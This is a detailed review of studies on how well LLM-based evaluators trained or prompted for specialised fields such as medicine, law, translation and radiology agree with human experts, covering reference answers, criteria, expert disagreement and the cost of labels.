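Researchers in machine translation were training evaluators on human ratings before language models became common judges. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) examines why such evaluators perform worse in a new field, using human experts throughout. The study used biomedical abstracts that 21 systems had translated in 11 language directions, such as English to German. Linguists with medical experience marked the type and severity of each error, producing about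 25,000 annotated segments. Other translators wrote new reference translations because some of the originals may have been poor or machine-made.

The study compared how well the metrics performed on this text and on data from WMT, an annual translation conference. WMT's text comes from news, online shopping, social media and conversation. Translation metrics are usually trained on human ratings from past WMT conferences.

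| Kind of metric | How it works | Change from WMT to biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, TER | Count matching words or characters | Correlation with human ratings rose |
| BERTScore, Prism | Use a language model that has had no training on ratings | Correlation rose |
| COMET, UniTE, BLEURT | Use a language model trained on human ratings | Correlation fell |
| GEMBA, AutoMQM | Prompt a large general model | Lead over word-matching metrics shrank sharply |

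A raw drop in correlation would be hard to interpret, since 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% in WMT. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over word-matching metrics, which aren't trained on any data. For the metrics trained on ratings, this lead shrank on the biomedical text and sometimes disappeared. The method assumes that word matching works equally well in both domains, which is plausible but unproven. It can't show whether unfamiliar text affects the prompted models in the same way, because their makers don't publish their training data.

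Three follow-up experiments on COMET narrowed down the cause:

- Zouhar and colleagues varied the number of training passes over the WMT ratings. If training had erased an existing skill, biomedical performance would have risen and then collapsed. Instead, it was mediocre at every stage.
- They added biomedical ratings to the training. COMET's correlation with the experts rose from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, so its design can handle biomedical text.
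- They trained the underlying language model on more text from the field, without ratings. BERTScore, which uses the same language model, improved. COMET didn't.

COMET's weakness therefore came from the ratings it learned from, and training on more medical text didn't fix it. This is the best evidence in this section that an evaluator needs labelled judgments from its own field, though it concerns one field and a much older kind of model. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms, so ratings from outside the field remained quite useful there, though less so than elsewhere.

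### A radiology evaluator beyond chest X-rays

GREEN, the error-listing method that Bologna and colleagues ran with GPT-4.1 mini, originally came with its own small evaluator. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters to compare a candidate radiology report with a reference. The model lists the findings that match and sorts the errors into six types, such as a missing finding or a wrong location, separating those that could change a patient's care from those that couldn't. The score is

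$$\text{GREEN}=\frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings}+\text{significant errors}}$$

so a report with six matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.75.

The training data were 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, with errors listed by GPT-4. On 200 pairs that six radiologists had checked, the chosen model's count of significant errors differed from the radiologists' average by 1.54, about the same as GPT-4's 1.51. Training on radiology text first reduced LLaMA-2's difference from 2.62 to 1.54 but made almost no difference for the smaller Phi-2 (2.10 and 2.08). Text from the field can therefore help an evaluator, although it didn't help COMET.

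To test transfer, Ostmeier and colleagues made another 50,000 pairs from reports on X-rays, CT, MRI and ultrasound, and took 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports from Stanford's medical centre. They tested GREEN on both sets before and after training it on part of the 50,000. The last two columns show how far off its count of significant errors was on average.

| Test reports | Significant errors per report | Chest X-ray training only | With further training |
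|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 3.1 | 0.70 | – |
| Mixed imaging | 2.24 | 1.05 | 0.61 |
| Abdominal CT | 9.19 | 5.31 | 3.12 |

GREEN was off by 23% of the errors present on chest X-rays, 47% on mixed imaging and 58% on abdominal CT. Further training on extra data reduced the last two figures to 27% and 34%, recovering much of the accuracy lost outside chest X-rays, even on CT reports from a different hospital.

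However, the counts treated as correct in the first two rows came from GPT-4, and 15 reports is a very small sample. The further training also increased the total amount of data by 50%. Without a version trained on 50,000 more chest X-ray pairs, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new types of imaging and how much from the additional data.

Later tests of GREEN on CT have had mixed results. Sharma and colleagues had clinical experts rate 175 chest CT reports on which eight metrics gave conflicting scores. GREEN correlated best with the experts' ratings, at 0.70, and the next best metric reached 0.53. CRG, the only one of the clinical metrics designed for CT, correlated negatively. *RadAgent* (2026), also on chest CT, reports that GREEN has a pronounced length bias. Its score can drop drastically when the reference spells out many normal findings and the candidate report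 concentrates on the abnormal ones. The two results are compatible, since a metric can rank reports better than other metrics do and still penalise a concise style.

GREEN still does well on chest X-rays. *CRIMSON* (2026), which introduces a competing metric, reports a correlation of 0.71 to 0.85 between GREEN's error counts and radiologists' counts, depending on how the candidate reports were chosen. *RadEval* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter version of GREEN trained on the original data plus 50,000 pairs from CT, MRI and ultrasound. It reportedly performs about as well as larger versions.

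### How far general models agree with experts

A developer could also skip training and prompt a large general model. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, writing 25 instructions in dietetics and 25 in mental health. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better of two responses to instructions in their own field, and a general model judged the same pairs. The model agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. Chance agreement with two options is about 50%, so these figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.36 and 0.28.

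Many later studies report higher agreement. In their review of 134 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues compare 13 that report a rate of agreement with experts. The rates range from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Agreement tends to be highest on narrow tasks with explicit criteria and is low on open-ended counselling. A newer model doesn't guarantee high agreement. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, on a task that involved deciding whether a match between biomedical terms was correct, too broad, too narrow or unrelated.

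The review also reports that these evaluators can use fluent medical language while reasoning shallowly about the domain. In studies of diagnosis coding, evaluators confused chronic conditions with newly inferred ones and mishandled conditions from the patient's past, which made the models they were evaluating look better than they were. In studies of relations between biomedical concepts, even evaluators adapted to the field struggled with ambiguous terms and implied connections. Recent frontier models can also be brittle. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed well with experts when validating medical concepts (kappa 0.78), but much less when researchers altered the concepts (kappa 0.24).

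Other failures are less specific to medicine. Evaluators mistake good organisation for completeness and a confident tone for expertise. They sometimes misdescribe the response they are grading, and one evaluator based on GPT-4o changed the matching problem it was meant to grade. An evaluator may also miss errors that it would make itself, which is a risk when it and the generator belong to the same model family.

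Models sometimes show low agreement with experts because the experts disagree with each other. The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues notes that on complex reasoning tasks, models agreed with physicians almost as often as physicians agreed with each other. Training on physicians' labels can't raise a model's agreement with physicians far above the level of agreement among physicians.

Long lists of narrow criteria are at the other extreme. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini and eight trained annotators applied 3,864 criteria to responses from one generator, GLM-5, in English and Chinese. The model and the annotators agreed on 95% of the criteria overall and on at least 91% in every category. High raw agreement is easier to reach if the generator meets most of the criteria, and another generator could produce a different figure. Still, a small specialist evaluator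 would have little left to improve on this kind of task.

### Small specialists against newer general models

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent comparison of a specialist evaluator with general models. The specialist, PrecepTron, is the open model Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned with LoRA on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. The paper compares it with three frontier models, which received only the scoring criteria.

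Each cell of the table gives the percentage of scores close to the physicians', followed by kappa. "Close" means within 1 point on a five-point scale or within 10% of the maximum score. This version of kappa penalises large misses more than small ones. The last column shows how well physicians agreed with each other.

| Task | Qwen3-32B, untrained | PrecepTron | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Physicians |
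|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, published cases | 82 (0.55) | 92 (0.71) | 74 (0.56) | 83 (0.62) | 87 (0.65) | 92 (0.68) |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46 (0.62) | 61 (0.80) | 28 (0.48) | 68 (0.80) | 30 (0.54) | 67 (0.92) |
| Management decisions | 72 (0.75) | 80 (0.78) | 84 (0.88) | 80 (0.88) | 71 (0.86) | 95 (0.90) |
| Consultation notes | 76 (0.54) | 81 (0.80) | 82 (0.81) | 78 (0.71) | 75 (0.58) | 77 (0.83) |
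| Diagnosis, emergency cases | 87 (0.68) | 91 (0.60) | 91 (0.77) | 86 (0.73) | 87 (0.72) | 88 (0.66) |

By the share of close scores, PrecepTron beats GPT-5 on all five tasks and is about level with Claude and Gemini, except on published cases and diagnostic reasoning, where Claude does poorly. But all three general models have a higher kappa than PrecepTron on management decisions and emergency cases, and training lowered PrecepTron's kappa on emergency cases. The table shows a single training run, in which PrecepTron's kappa on consultation notes was 0.80. Over three runs, it averaged 0.72.

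The general models seem to err partly in how strictly they grade. On published cases, Claude's scores averaged 71% and the physicians' averaged 88%, but on emergency cases Claude gave higher scores than they did. A model with enough medical knowledge can still misjudge how many points a particular panel takes off for a vague diagnosis. Graded examples supply that information, so some of PrecepTron's improvement probably comes from learning the panel's grading habits.

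The frontier models might have narrowed the gap if they had been given the same examples, or if a calibration layer had corrected their scores. Buckley and colleagues added examples to the prompt only for Qwen3-32B, and this didn't help consistently. They also found that the three frontier models didn't systematically favour their own responses on the four tasks tested.

In *Beyond Correctness*, De Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator with 8 billion parameters. It matched or beat frontier models on two of five biomedical tasks, but the frontier models were ahead on average. A small specialist can therefore compete on the tasks it was trained for, though developers have to check each task, and check again as general models improve.

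### What general training is worth in law

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese law, tests general training data more broadly than any study in medicine. Its first author also led the 2024 study of chat evaluators. The researchers collected 1,331 pairs of responses to legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Rules or a commercial model scored the responses, and the researchers kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed about which response was better. They then tested general models and evaluators trained on general preferences.

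The large general models were the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the right response 86.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 83.7%, while the best trained evaluator reached 78.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that general preferences hardly transfer to law, but comparing trained evaluators with much larger general models can't show how well the preferences transferred. That requires comparing each trained evaluator with its own base model, which the table does using the study's accuracy figures. The table also includes evaluators that Huang and colleagues trained on legal pairs.

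| Base model | No evaluator training | Trained on general pairs | Trained on legal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2 | 71.4 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4 | 67.0 to 70.9 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.8 | 68.2 | 63.8 to 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7 | 78.1 to 78.3 | 68.4 to 79.0 |

General training helped in six of seven cases, usually by 2 to 4 points, so general preferences transfer to law. But the gains are too small to make up for the difference in size between these models and the largest ones.

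Legal training gave less consistent results and did not always help. Huang and colleagues built 39,000 legal pairs, using GPT-5.2 to score the responses against reference answers. They trained evaluators on either 6,000 pairs or the full set. One type of evaluator writes out a verdict, and the other outputs only a number. With Qwen3-8B, the written type reached 79.0% after training on the full set, but the numerical type did worse than the untrained model with either amount of data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the numerical type did better, gaining 7 points from training on the 6,000 pairs.

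Switching to a newer base model helped more than either kind of training. Moving from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B added 10 points without any evaluator training, and the untrained Qwen3-8B beat every version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on legal data. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy rose from 74.6% for GPT-4o to 83.7% for GPT-5.5. The case for relying on general data depends largely on this kind of progress, which requires nothing from the evaluator's developer.

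It is less clear which part of general training produces the improvement. Having a model reason before giving its verdict changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. Knowledge of the field is also not enough to judge well. LegalOne-8B, a language model specialised in law, beat Qwen3-8B by 7 points on questions of legal knowledge but lost by 16 on judging legal writing, and finished a point behind overall.

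### The missing matched-data study

No published study seems to train the same evaluator on equal amounts of in-domain and general data and test both versions against expert labels, though one could exist, since the literature is scattered. The legal results for Qwen3-8B come close to this comparison, and the best legal version scores less than a point above the general ones. But the evaluators also differ in training method, amount of data and source of labels, and with 1,331 test pairs, a one-point difference could be due to chance.

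The GREEN and COMET studies added in-domain data to general or neighbouring data instead of replacing it. COMET had already been trained on so many WMT ratings that another 1,000 would probably have done little, so its improvement with 1,000 biomedical ratings is the more convincing of the two results. Singh and colleagues matched the amounts of data, but they varied only the generator, and their labels came from known final answers.

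A proper test in medicine would also have to use the same source of labels for both training sets. If physicians labelled the medical cases and a language model labelled the general ones, the evaluator trained on medical cases might perform better only because its labels were better.

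## What experts must supply: criteria, reference answers and labels

Physicians can give the developer of an evaluator more than gold labels. They can also write criteria for judging responses, and reference answers to the questions. Suppose again that a patient on warfarin asks what will relieve a headache, and a model suggests ibuprofen. An expert could provide any of these:

| Input | Example | What the evaluator gets from it | What is still missing |
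|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | "Fail any answer that recommends a drug that is dangerous with the patient's other medicines." | A standard that applies to every question | Knowledge of which drugs are dangerous together |
| Reference answer | "Paracetamol. Avoid ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin." | The facts for this question | Which other answers are acceptable, and how much each omission matters |
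| Verdict | "Ibuprofen relieves most headaches": fail | The expert's decision about one response | The reason for the decision |

Developers can put criteria, references and a few verdicts as worked examples in the prompt, but training with SFT, DPO or GRPO requires many more verdicts.

A single verdict is ambiguous. From the "fail" in the table, an evaluator could learn that ibuprofen is a bad answer, that short answers are bad, or that answers need a warning. Seeing the expert pass the same answer for a patient who takes no other medicines would rule out all three. This makes near-identical cases with opposite labels especially useful.

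Many benchmarks combine these inputs. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests second opinions from teams of simulated specialists, gives its evaluator a definition of each criterion and a description of each score from 0 to 3. The evaluator is given the reference diagnosis for only one criterion, so the diagnosis can't bias its other scores. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, scores completeness against an expert-verified reference, but judges consistency with established medical knowledge separately, without a reference.

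### Judging with and without a reference answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested what reference answers add to evaluation. They had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions, collected responses from six models, and had three people grade each response as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then served as evaluators.

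Every evaluator agreed more with the experts when it had an expert's reference answer. The small Qwen2.5-7B with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one. The reference mattered most on questions the evaluator couldn't answer itself. GPT-4o's kappa in pairwise judging on those questions dropped from 0.86 to 0.16 when its own answers served as the references.

A wrong reference answer can be worse than none. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with an expert's reference, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with one that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. These figures exclude the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear consensus, so they describe the easier cases. References can also be wrong by accident. The 40 maths and reasoning questions came from a popular benchmark with references by GPT-4, and 15 of the 40 references were wrong or reached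 the right answer by invalid reasoning.

Most of the finance questions have one right answer, but a patient's question may have several. In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) varied the number of reference answers for questions about wounds and skin conditions, most of which came with photographs. The table shows the average correlation between each evaluator's scores and physicians' overall ratings.

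| Questions and evaluator | No reference | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wounds, GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Wounds, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Skin conditions, GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Skin conditions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

One reference answer always helped. Adding more kept helping for wounds but not for skin conditions, possibly because the dermatology references differed more from one another. Without a reference, the evaluators had to rely on the question and the photographs, so their low scores may partly reflect how poorly these 2024 models read medical images.

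An evaluator can also misjudge good answers because they differ from the reference. Yim and colleagues took one expert's answer to each wound question and had GPT-4o score it against two other experts' answers. The experts' answers in English averaged 0.55 out of 1, while GPT-4o's own answers averaged 0.61. But the experts accepted 97.5% of one another's answers and only 86% of GPT-4o's. The comparison isn't quite even, since GPT-4o was grading itself and scored its own answers against three references instead of two. However, *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* reports a similar problem. Its evaluator relied more than the medical experts did on surface overlap with the reference, and often missed errors of context.

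The source material can matter as much as a reference answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only what evaluators saw on seven public benchmarks. What the evaluators saw made more difference than which of three evaluators was used, even though their prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from an evaluator that hadn't seen the task's constraints, the answers got worse.

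None of these studies trained the evaluators. A family of medical evaluators from 2026, built on Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, could help address this gap because it includes versions with and without references. *std-grpo-with-ref* was trained by GRPO with expert reference answers, while *MetaEval* and *con-cord/Mod1_2-no-ref* (2026) work without them. However, the model cards don't describe the training data or report results, and no published paper seems to accompany the models. *MetaEval* was also trained by a different method, so even a direct comparison with *std-grpo-with-ref* wouldn't isolate the effect of the references.

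### PDSQI-9, a validated set of criteria

Some tasks, such as summarizing a patient's records, have no single reference answer because a response can be good in many ways. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin and colleagues therefore developed the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), a set of criteria for summaries written by language models. They adapted it from an older instrument for physicians' own notes, and experts revised the criteria over several rounds until they largely agreed. The nine criteria are whether a summary is cited, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and free of stigmatizing language. The criterion on stigmatizing language gets a yes or no, and the others get a score from 1 to 5.

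In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could apply the instrument. Seven physicians had scored 200 summaries, though not every physician scored all of them. The researchers used 160 for training and development and 40 for testing. Each evaluator received the patient's notes, the summary, the criteria and the specialty of the physician who would read it.

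SFT trained the model to reproduce each physician's scores. To make the evaluator less lenient, DPO used the physicians' median scores as the preferred output and the same scores with one point added to each as the rejected output. The table shows the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement on numerical scores, between the median of seven evaluator runs and the physicians' median.

| Evaluator | Instructions only | With scored examples in the prompt | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
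|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (OpenAI) | 0.803 | 0.818 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.762 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 | 0.698 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.332 | 0.004 | 0.356 | 0.560 |

The best evaluator was o3-mini with five examples in its prompt, and nearly all of its performance came from the written instructions. When it replaced any one physician on the panel, agreement didn't change significantly. Several copies of o3-mini discussing each summary did worse, at 0.768, partly because they converged too quickly on high scores.

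Training improved Llama a great deal, but it still performed far worse than models many times its size that had not been given this training. Mixtral, which is much larger than Llama, barely improved. Its ICC rose more on a second task, summarising patients' active diagnoses, from 0.596 to 0.666 with DPO, but with only 31 test summaries the confidence intervals overlap.

The ICC overstates agreement for some of these evaluators, because the version used in the study ignores constant differences between raters. Mixtral's scores were typically a point too high, even after training meant to prevent this. Krippendorff's alpha, which such differences lower, was 0.459 for trained Mixtral and 0.677 for o3-mini. The narrow confidence intervals also suggest that the study pooled scores from all the attributes. If so, part of the agreement may only reflect that all raters score some attributes higher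 than others.

The results show that 160 summaries were too few to turn this 8-billion-parameter model into a good evaluator with this recipe. Small evaluators may still be able to learn the task. Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and the rejected outputs used in DPO all showed the same kind of mistake, scoring everything a point too high. An evaluator could learn to avoid that mistake without learning to tell a thorough summary from an incomplete one.

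A physician took about ten minutes to score a summary, which Croxford and colleagues price at $50, compared with 22 seconds and 5 cents for o3-mini. At $50 per score, having all seven physicians score each of the 160 training summaries would cost $56,000.

### Adjusting the prompt for radiology summaries

Written criteria also need testing on the evaluator that will use them. Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, describe the problems they had with Russian-language records. They use "fine-tuning" to mean adjusting the prompt and the rating scale, and they didn't train any model's weights.

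Six models each summarised the records of 30 patients for a radiologist about to read an abdominal CT scan, producing 180 summaries. Eighteen radiologists scored the summaries in groups of three, and each group agreed on a score. Six open models with 20 to 33 billion parameters then scored the same summaries.

Borisov and colleagues tried rating scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points, and none was clearly best. The evaluators were sometimes inconsistent across scales. A Mistral model rated one summary's completeness at 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7, but only 4 out of 10, even though it identified the same flaws each time.

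The radiologists originally rated their overall satisfaction with each summary, but the researchers dropped this criterion for the evaluators because they couldn't define it precisely enough. They kept relevance, completeness, redundancy, structure, language and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the records).

Radiologists disagreed about what a summary should contain. Those who mainly see cancer patients wanted the type of therapy, the number of cycles and the tumour markers, while those who read preventive screening scans considered these details clutter. The researchers recommend recruiting experts from every group that will use the summaries. Another remedy is to specify the reader in the prompt, as Croxford and colleagues did by including the physician's specialty.

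The prompts varied in how much detail they gave about the scale. Some gave only its range, some described its two ends, and some described every point. Describing the two ends gave the best or joint best average agreement for all six evaluators. Describing every point was never best and tended to lower the scores, perhaps because the evaluators took off marks for each detail they didn't find.

The differences between prompts were small, mostly 0.01 to 0.05 on Kendall's coefficient of concordance, *W*. The researchers describe the agreement on relevance and completeness as moderate to high, but *W* is easy to misread. The study appears to compare two sets of scores, the evaluator's and the radiologists'. In that case

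$$W=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

where ρ is the rank correlation between them, so a *W* of 0.5 means no relationship at all. The best average, 0.66, then corresponds to a correlation of only 0.32. The researchers also compared settings on the same 180 summaries that they used to report the results, so the best setting may do worse on new records.

Agreement on hallucinations was lower still, with *W* between 0.37 and 0.55, but a confusing scale may be the reason. In the published key, 1 means that a summary contains a hallucination. Llama-3.3-70B, whose summaries the radiologists rated best for relevance, redundancy and structure, averaged 0.90 on this scale, and the lowest-rated model averaged 0.60. It would be odd if the best summaries had the most hallucinations, so the key may be reversed. Croxford and colleagues warn about this kind of confusion, citing an attribute named "Implausible" on which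 5 means highly plausible.

### Expert instructions help large evaluators more

A study from the oil industry suggests why detailed criteria didn't help the radiology evaluators. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had evaluators compare machine-written sentences about drilling operations with reference sentences. One output read much like a genuine report but had the wrong hole size, tool and depths.

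Researchers compared a minimal prompt, which asked for a single score, with instructions distilled from expert annotators. The expert instructions listed eight weighted criteria, with half the weight on whether the main operation matched. In one version, the evaluator combined the criteria into a score itself, and in another, a separate program did the arithmetic. The researchers recommend using the separate program.

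The expert instructions beat the minimal prompt by more as the evaluators got larger. Only models with at least 70 billion parameters reliably tracked the numbers and terminology. In smaller models, the structured prompt could amplify errors, because a mistake on a heavily weighted criterion directly affected the score.

If this holds in medicine, it is a problem for developers of small evaluators. Criteria take the least work from experts, since one set covers every question, but small models seem to benefit least from them. Small models may need training on verdicts to apply the criteria well. The study didn't test this, and drilling reports are much more formulaic than clinical text.

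### Scores on criteria or overall verdicts

Experts can also give verdicts without scoring each criterion. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares the two approaches in law. For each of 30 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three responses, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The same practising lawyers scored responses against detailed criteria and picked the better of two responses.

The pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than the criteria did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908 compared with 0.150, and took less than half the time. Language models showed the same pattern when they did the grading. One reason may be that experienced lawyers notice qualities that nobody thought to write down.

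The gap probably overstates the advantage of pairwise choices. The intended order is only a stand-in for quality, and prompts may have changed aspects of the responses that the criteria didn't cover. An overall preference also doesn't show which error made a response worse. A clinical evaluator that has to flag dangerous advice still needs a verdict on safety, because the better of two responses can be unsafe.

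### How disagreement limits training and testing

Whatever form the verdicts take, experts will disagree on some of them. Suppose each expert gives the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time and makes errors independently of the others.

- Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.
- A perfect evaluator matches one expert only when that expert is right, so it scores 90%.
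- A majority of three experts is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which happens 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of the time.

An evaluator that scores 90% against a single expert who is right 90% of the time may have no errors left to correct. Noisy labels also make evaluators look more alike. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time would match this expert on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of cases, so it would appear 16 points worse than a perfect evaluator, when the real gap is 20. Against the majority vote of three such experts, the gap would be 19 points.

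If a single expert labeled the training data, one label in ten would be wrong. If those errors were random, the evaluator would mainly need more examples, because the errors would form no pattern for it to learn. But if all three experts made the same mistakes on the same 10% of cases, the evaluator would learn those mistakes. The experts would agree perfectly, yet the majority label would still be right only 90% of the time. High agreement between experts is therefore weak evidence that their labels are right.

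Experts disagree substantially in practice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 labels from 186 physicians on HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Each label records whether a response meets a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had two graders. Under the simple model above, each physician would be right about 87% of the time. Because 77% of the labels were positive, much of the agreement could be chance, and the pooled kappa works out at only about 0.36.

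Replacing the strictest or most lenient physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. Differences in overall leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes both noise in physicians' judgement of particular cases and real differences in quality between responses, because the statistical model has no term for the individual case. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of this remainder as noise, which is too pessimistic.

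### Error or a difference of opinion

The simple model treats every disagreement as somebody's mistake. In practice, disagreements have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

Missing information is one source of disagreement among experts that developers can fix. For HealthBench, physicians tagged the kind of uncertainty in each question in a separate process. Where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Where the medical answer itself was uncertain, the rate was almost unchanged, at 13.4%. One possible reason is that physicians who don't know the best treatment can still agree on whether a response admits the uncertainty. But different kinds of question came with different criteria, which may explain part of the pattern, and the tags accounted for only about 3% of the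 variation in disagreement.

Slips and wavering judgement are another cause. Showing an expert the same case again some weeks later tests for this directly. No physician in HealthBench graded a case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. A majority vote is a reasonable remedy here because it cancels out random errors.

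A disagreement is more likely to be a real difference of opinion if each expert has all the relevant information, gives the same verdict when asked again, and keeps it after hearing the other's reasons. The oncology and screening radiologists are an example, and a majority vote among them would produce labels that depend on who was on the panel. If the difference depends on the reader's specialty or the hospital's practice, the developer can add that information to the input and keep both verdicts. If it doesn't, the developer can train the evaluator to predict the share of experts who would pass the response, or leave the case out of training.

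All of this requires the developer to keep each expert's label and reasons. Borisov and colleagues had each group agree on a single score, which removes some errors but hides lasting differences of opinion. Croxford and colleagues used the individual scores for SFT, so the training data paired the same summary with several different scores, and then used the median score for DPO.

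## How many expert labels are enough

Croxford and colleagues estimate that one physician's score of a clinical summary costs $50, so 100 labels would cost $5,000 and 10,000 would cost $500,000. Yes-or-no verdicts on short answers are cheaper, but few developers can afford thousands of them from specialists.

The number of labels needed depends mainly on what they are used for. Some evaluators already rank answers well but score them too leniently, so a developer can use the labels to adjust the scores without retraining the model. Others have been trained to judge general text and need to adapt to a new field. A general model that has never been trained as an evaluator may have to learn the whole task from the labels.

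### One hundred labels in French medicine

Belmadani's study of French medical answers is the clearest attempt to teach a model the whole task with very little data. Only 100 of its 184 training examples have labels from a clinician. The other 84 are swapped or paraphrased answers, which are probably easier to judge than real ones, so anything the model learned about borderline answers must have come mostly from the 100 clinician-labeled examples.

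For the test, Belmadani and colleagues took 100 questions from *MediQAl* and had five generators answer each one. A physician specialising in neurovascular medicine graded all 500 answers and accepted 150. The table shows the counts implied by the published percentages, with kappa calculated from those counts.

| Evaluator | Good answers accepted (of 150) | Bad answers rejected (of 350) | Accuracy | Kappa |
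|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 0 | 350 | 70.0% | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, untrained | 147 | 88 | 47.0% | 0.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, SFT | 137 | 134 | 54.2% | 0.21 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, SFT then GRPO | 95 | 262 | 71.4% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48 | 335 | 76.6% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 315 | 76.2% | 0.38 |
| MedGemma-27B | 108 | 251 | 71.8% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84 | 304 | 77.6% | 0.45 |

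Training raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, by 24 points, but the trained model is only 1.4 points more accurate than answering "no" every time. Its verdicts differ from a constant "no" only on the 183 answers it accepted, and it was right to accept about half of them (95 right, 88 wrong).

Accuracy is a poor measure here because 70% of the answers were bad, so rejecting more answers almost always raises it. Training led the model to reject 174 more bad answers and 52 more good ones. If half the test answers had been good, with the same rejection rates for good and bad answers, accuracy would have risen from 62% to 69%, a gain of 7.5 points instead of 24.

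The evaluator did learn something, since 52% of the answers it accepts are good, compared with 17% of those it rejects. Its kappa of 0.36 is between those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is respectable for a model of its size. Belmadani and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to that of larger models adapted to medicine, and MedGemma's kappa is indeed close, at 0.39. But none of these evaluators agrees well with the physician.

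The gain in accuracy is far too large to be chance, but the gain in F1, from 52.6% to 57.1%, was not significant (p = 0.13 in a permutation test). Nor was the rise in correlation with the physician's verdicts, from 0.27 to 0.36 (p = 0.11). The study also gives bootstrap p-values for both measures, but these are best ignored because the published formula counts how often a resampled difference is larger than the observed one. Resampled differences centre on the observed difference, so this happens about half the time whether or not the gain is real. All six bootstrap p-values are between 0.50 and 0.55, as this would predict.

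Much of the change was in how strict the model was. The untrained model accepted 82% of the answers, the trained one accepted 37%, and the physician accepted 30%. A developer might get part of this improvement without training, by raising the probability that the untrained model must assign to "equivalent" for an answer to be accepted. The study didn't test this, so it can't show how much of the gain required training.

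### Which answers the French evaluator learned to judge

The results also differ greatly between generators. Each row of this table covers 100 answers to the same questions. The last two columns show the evaluator's accuracy after SFT and GRPO and the accuracy of rejecting every answer.

| Generator | Average length in characters | Accepted by physician | Accepted by evaluator | Accuracy | Rejecting all |
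|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 1,853 | 35 | 46 | 67% | 65% |
| MedGemma-4B | 1,909 | 34 | 50 | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,620 | 37 | 64 | 59% | 63% |
| Llama-13B, fine-tuned | 121 | 29 | 11 | 78% | 71% |
| Qwen-4B, fine-tuned | 296 | 15 | 12 | 85% | 85% |

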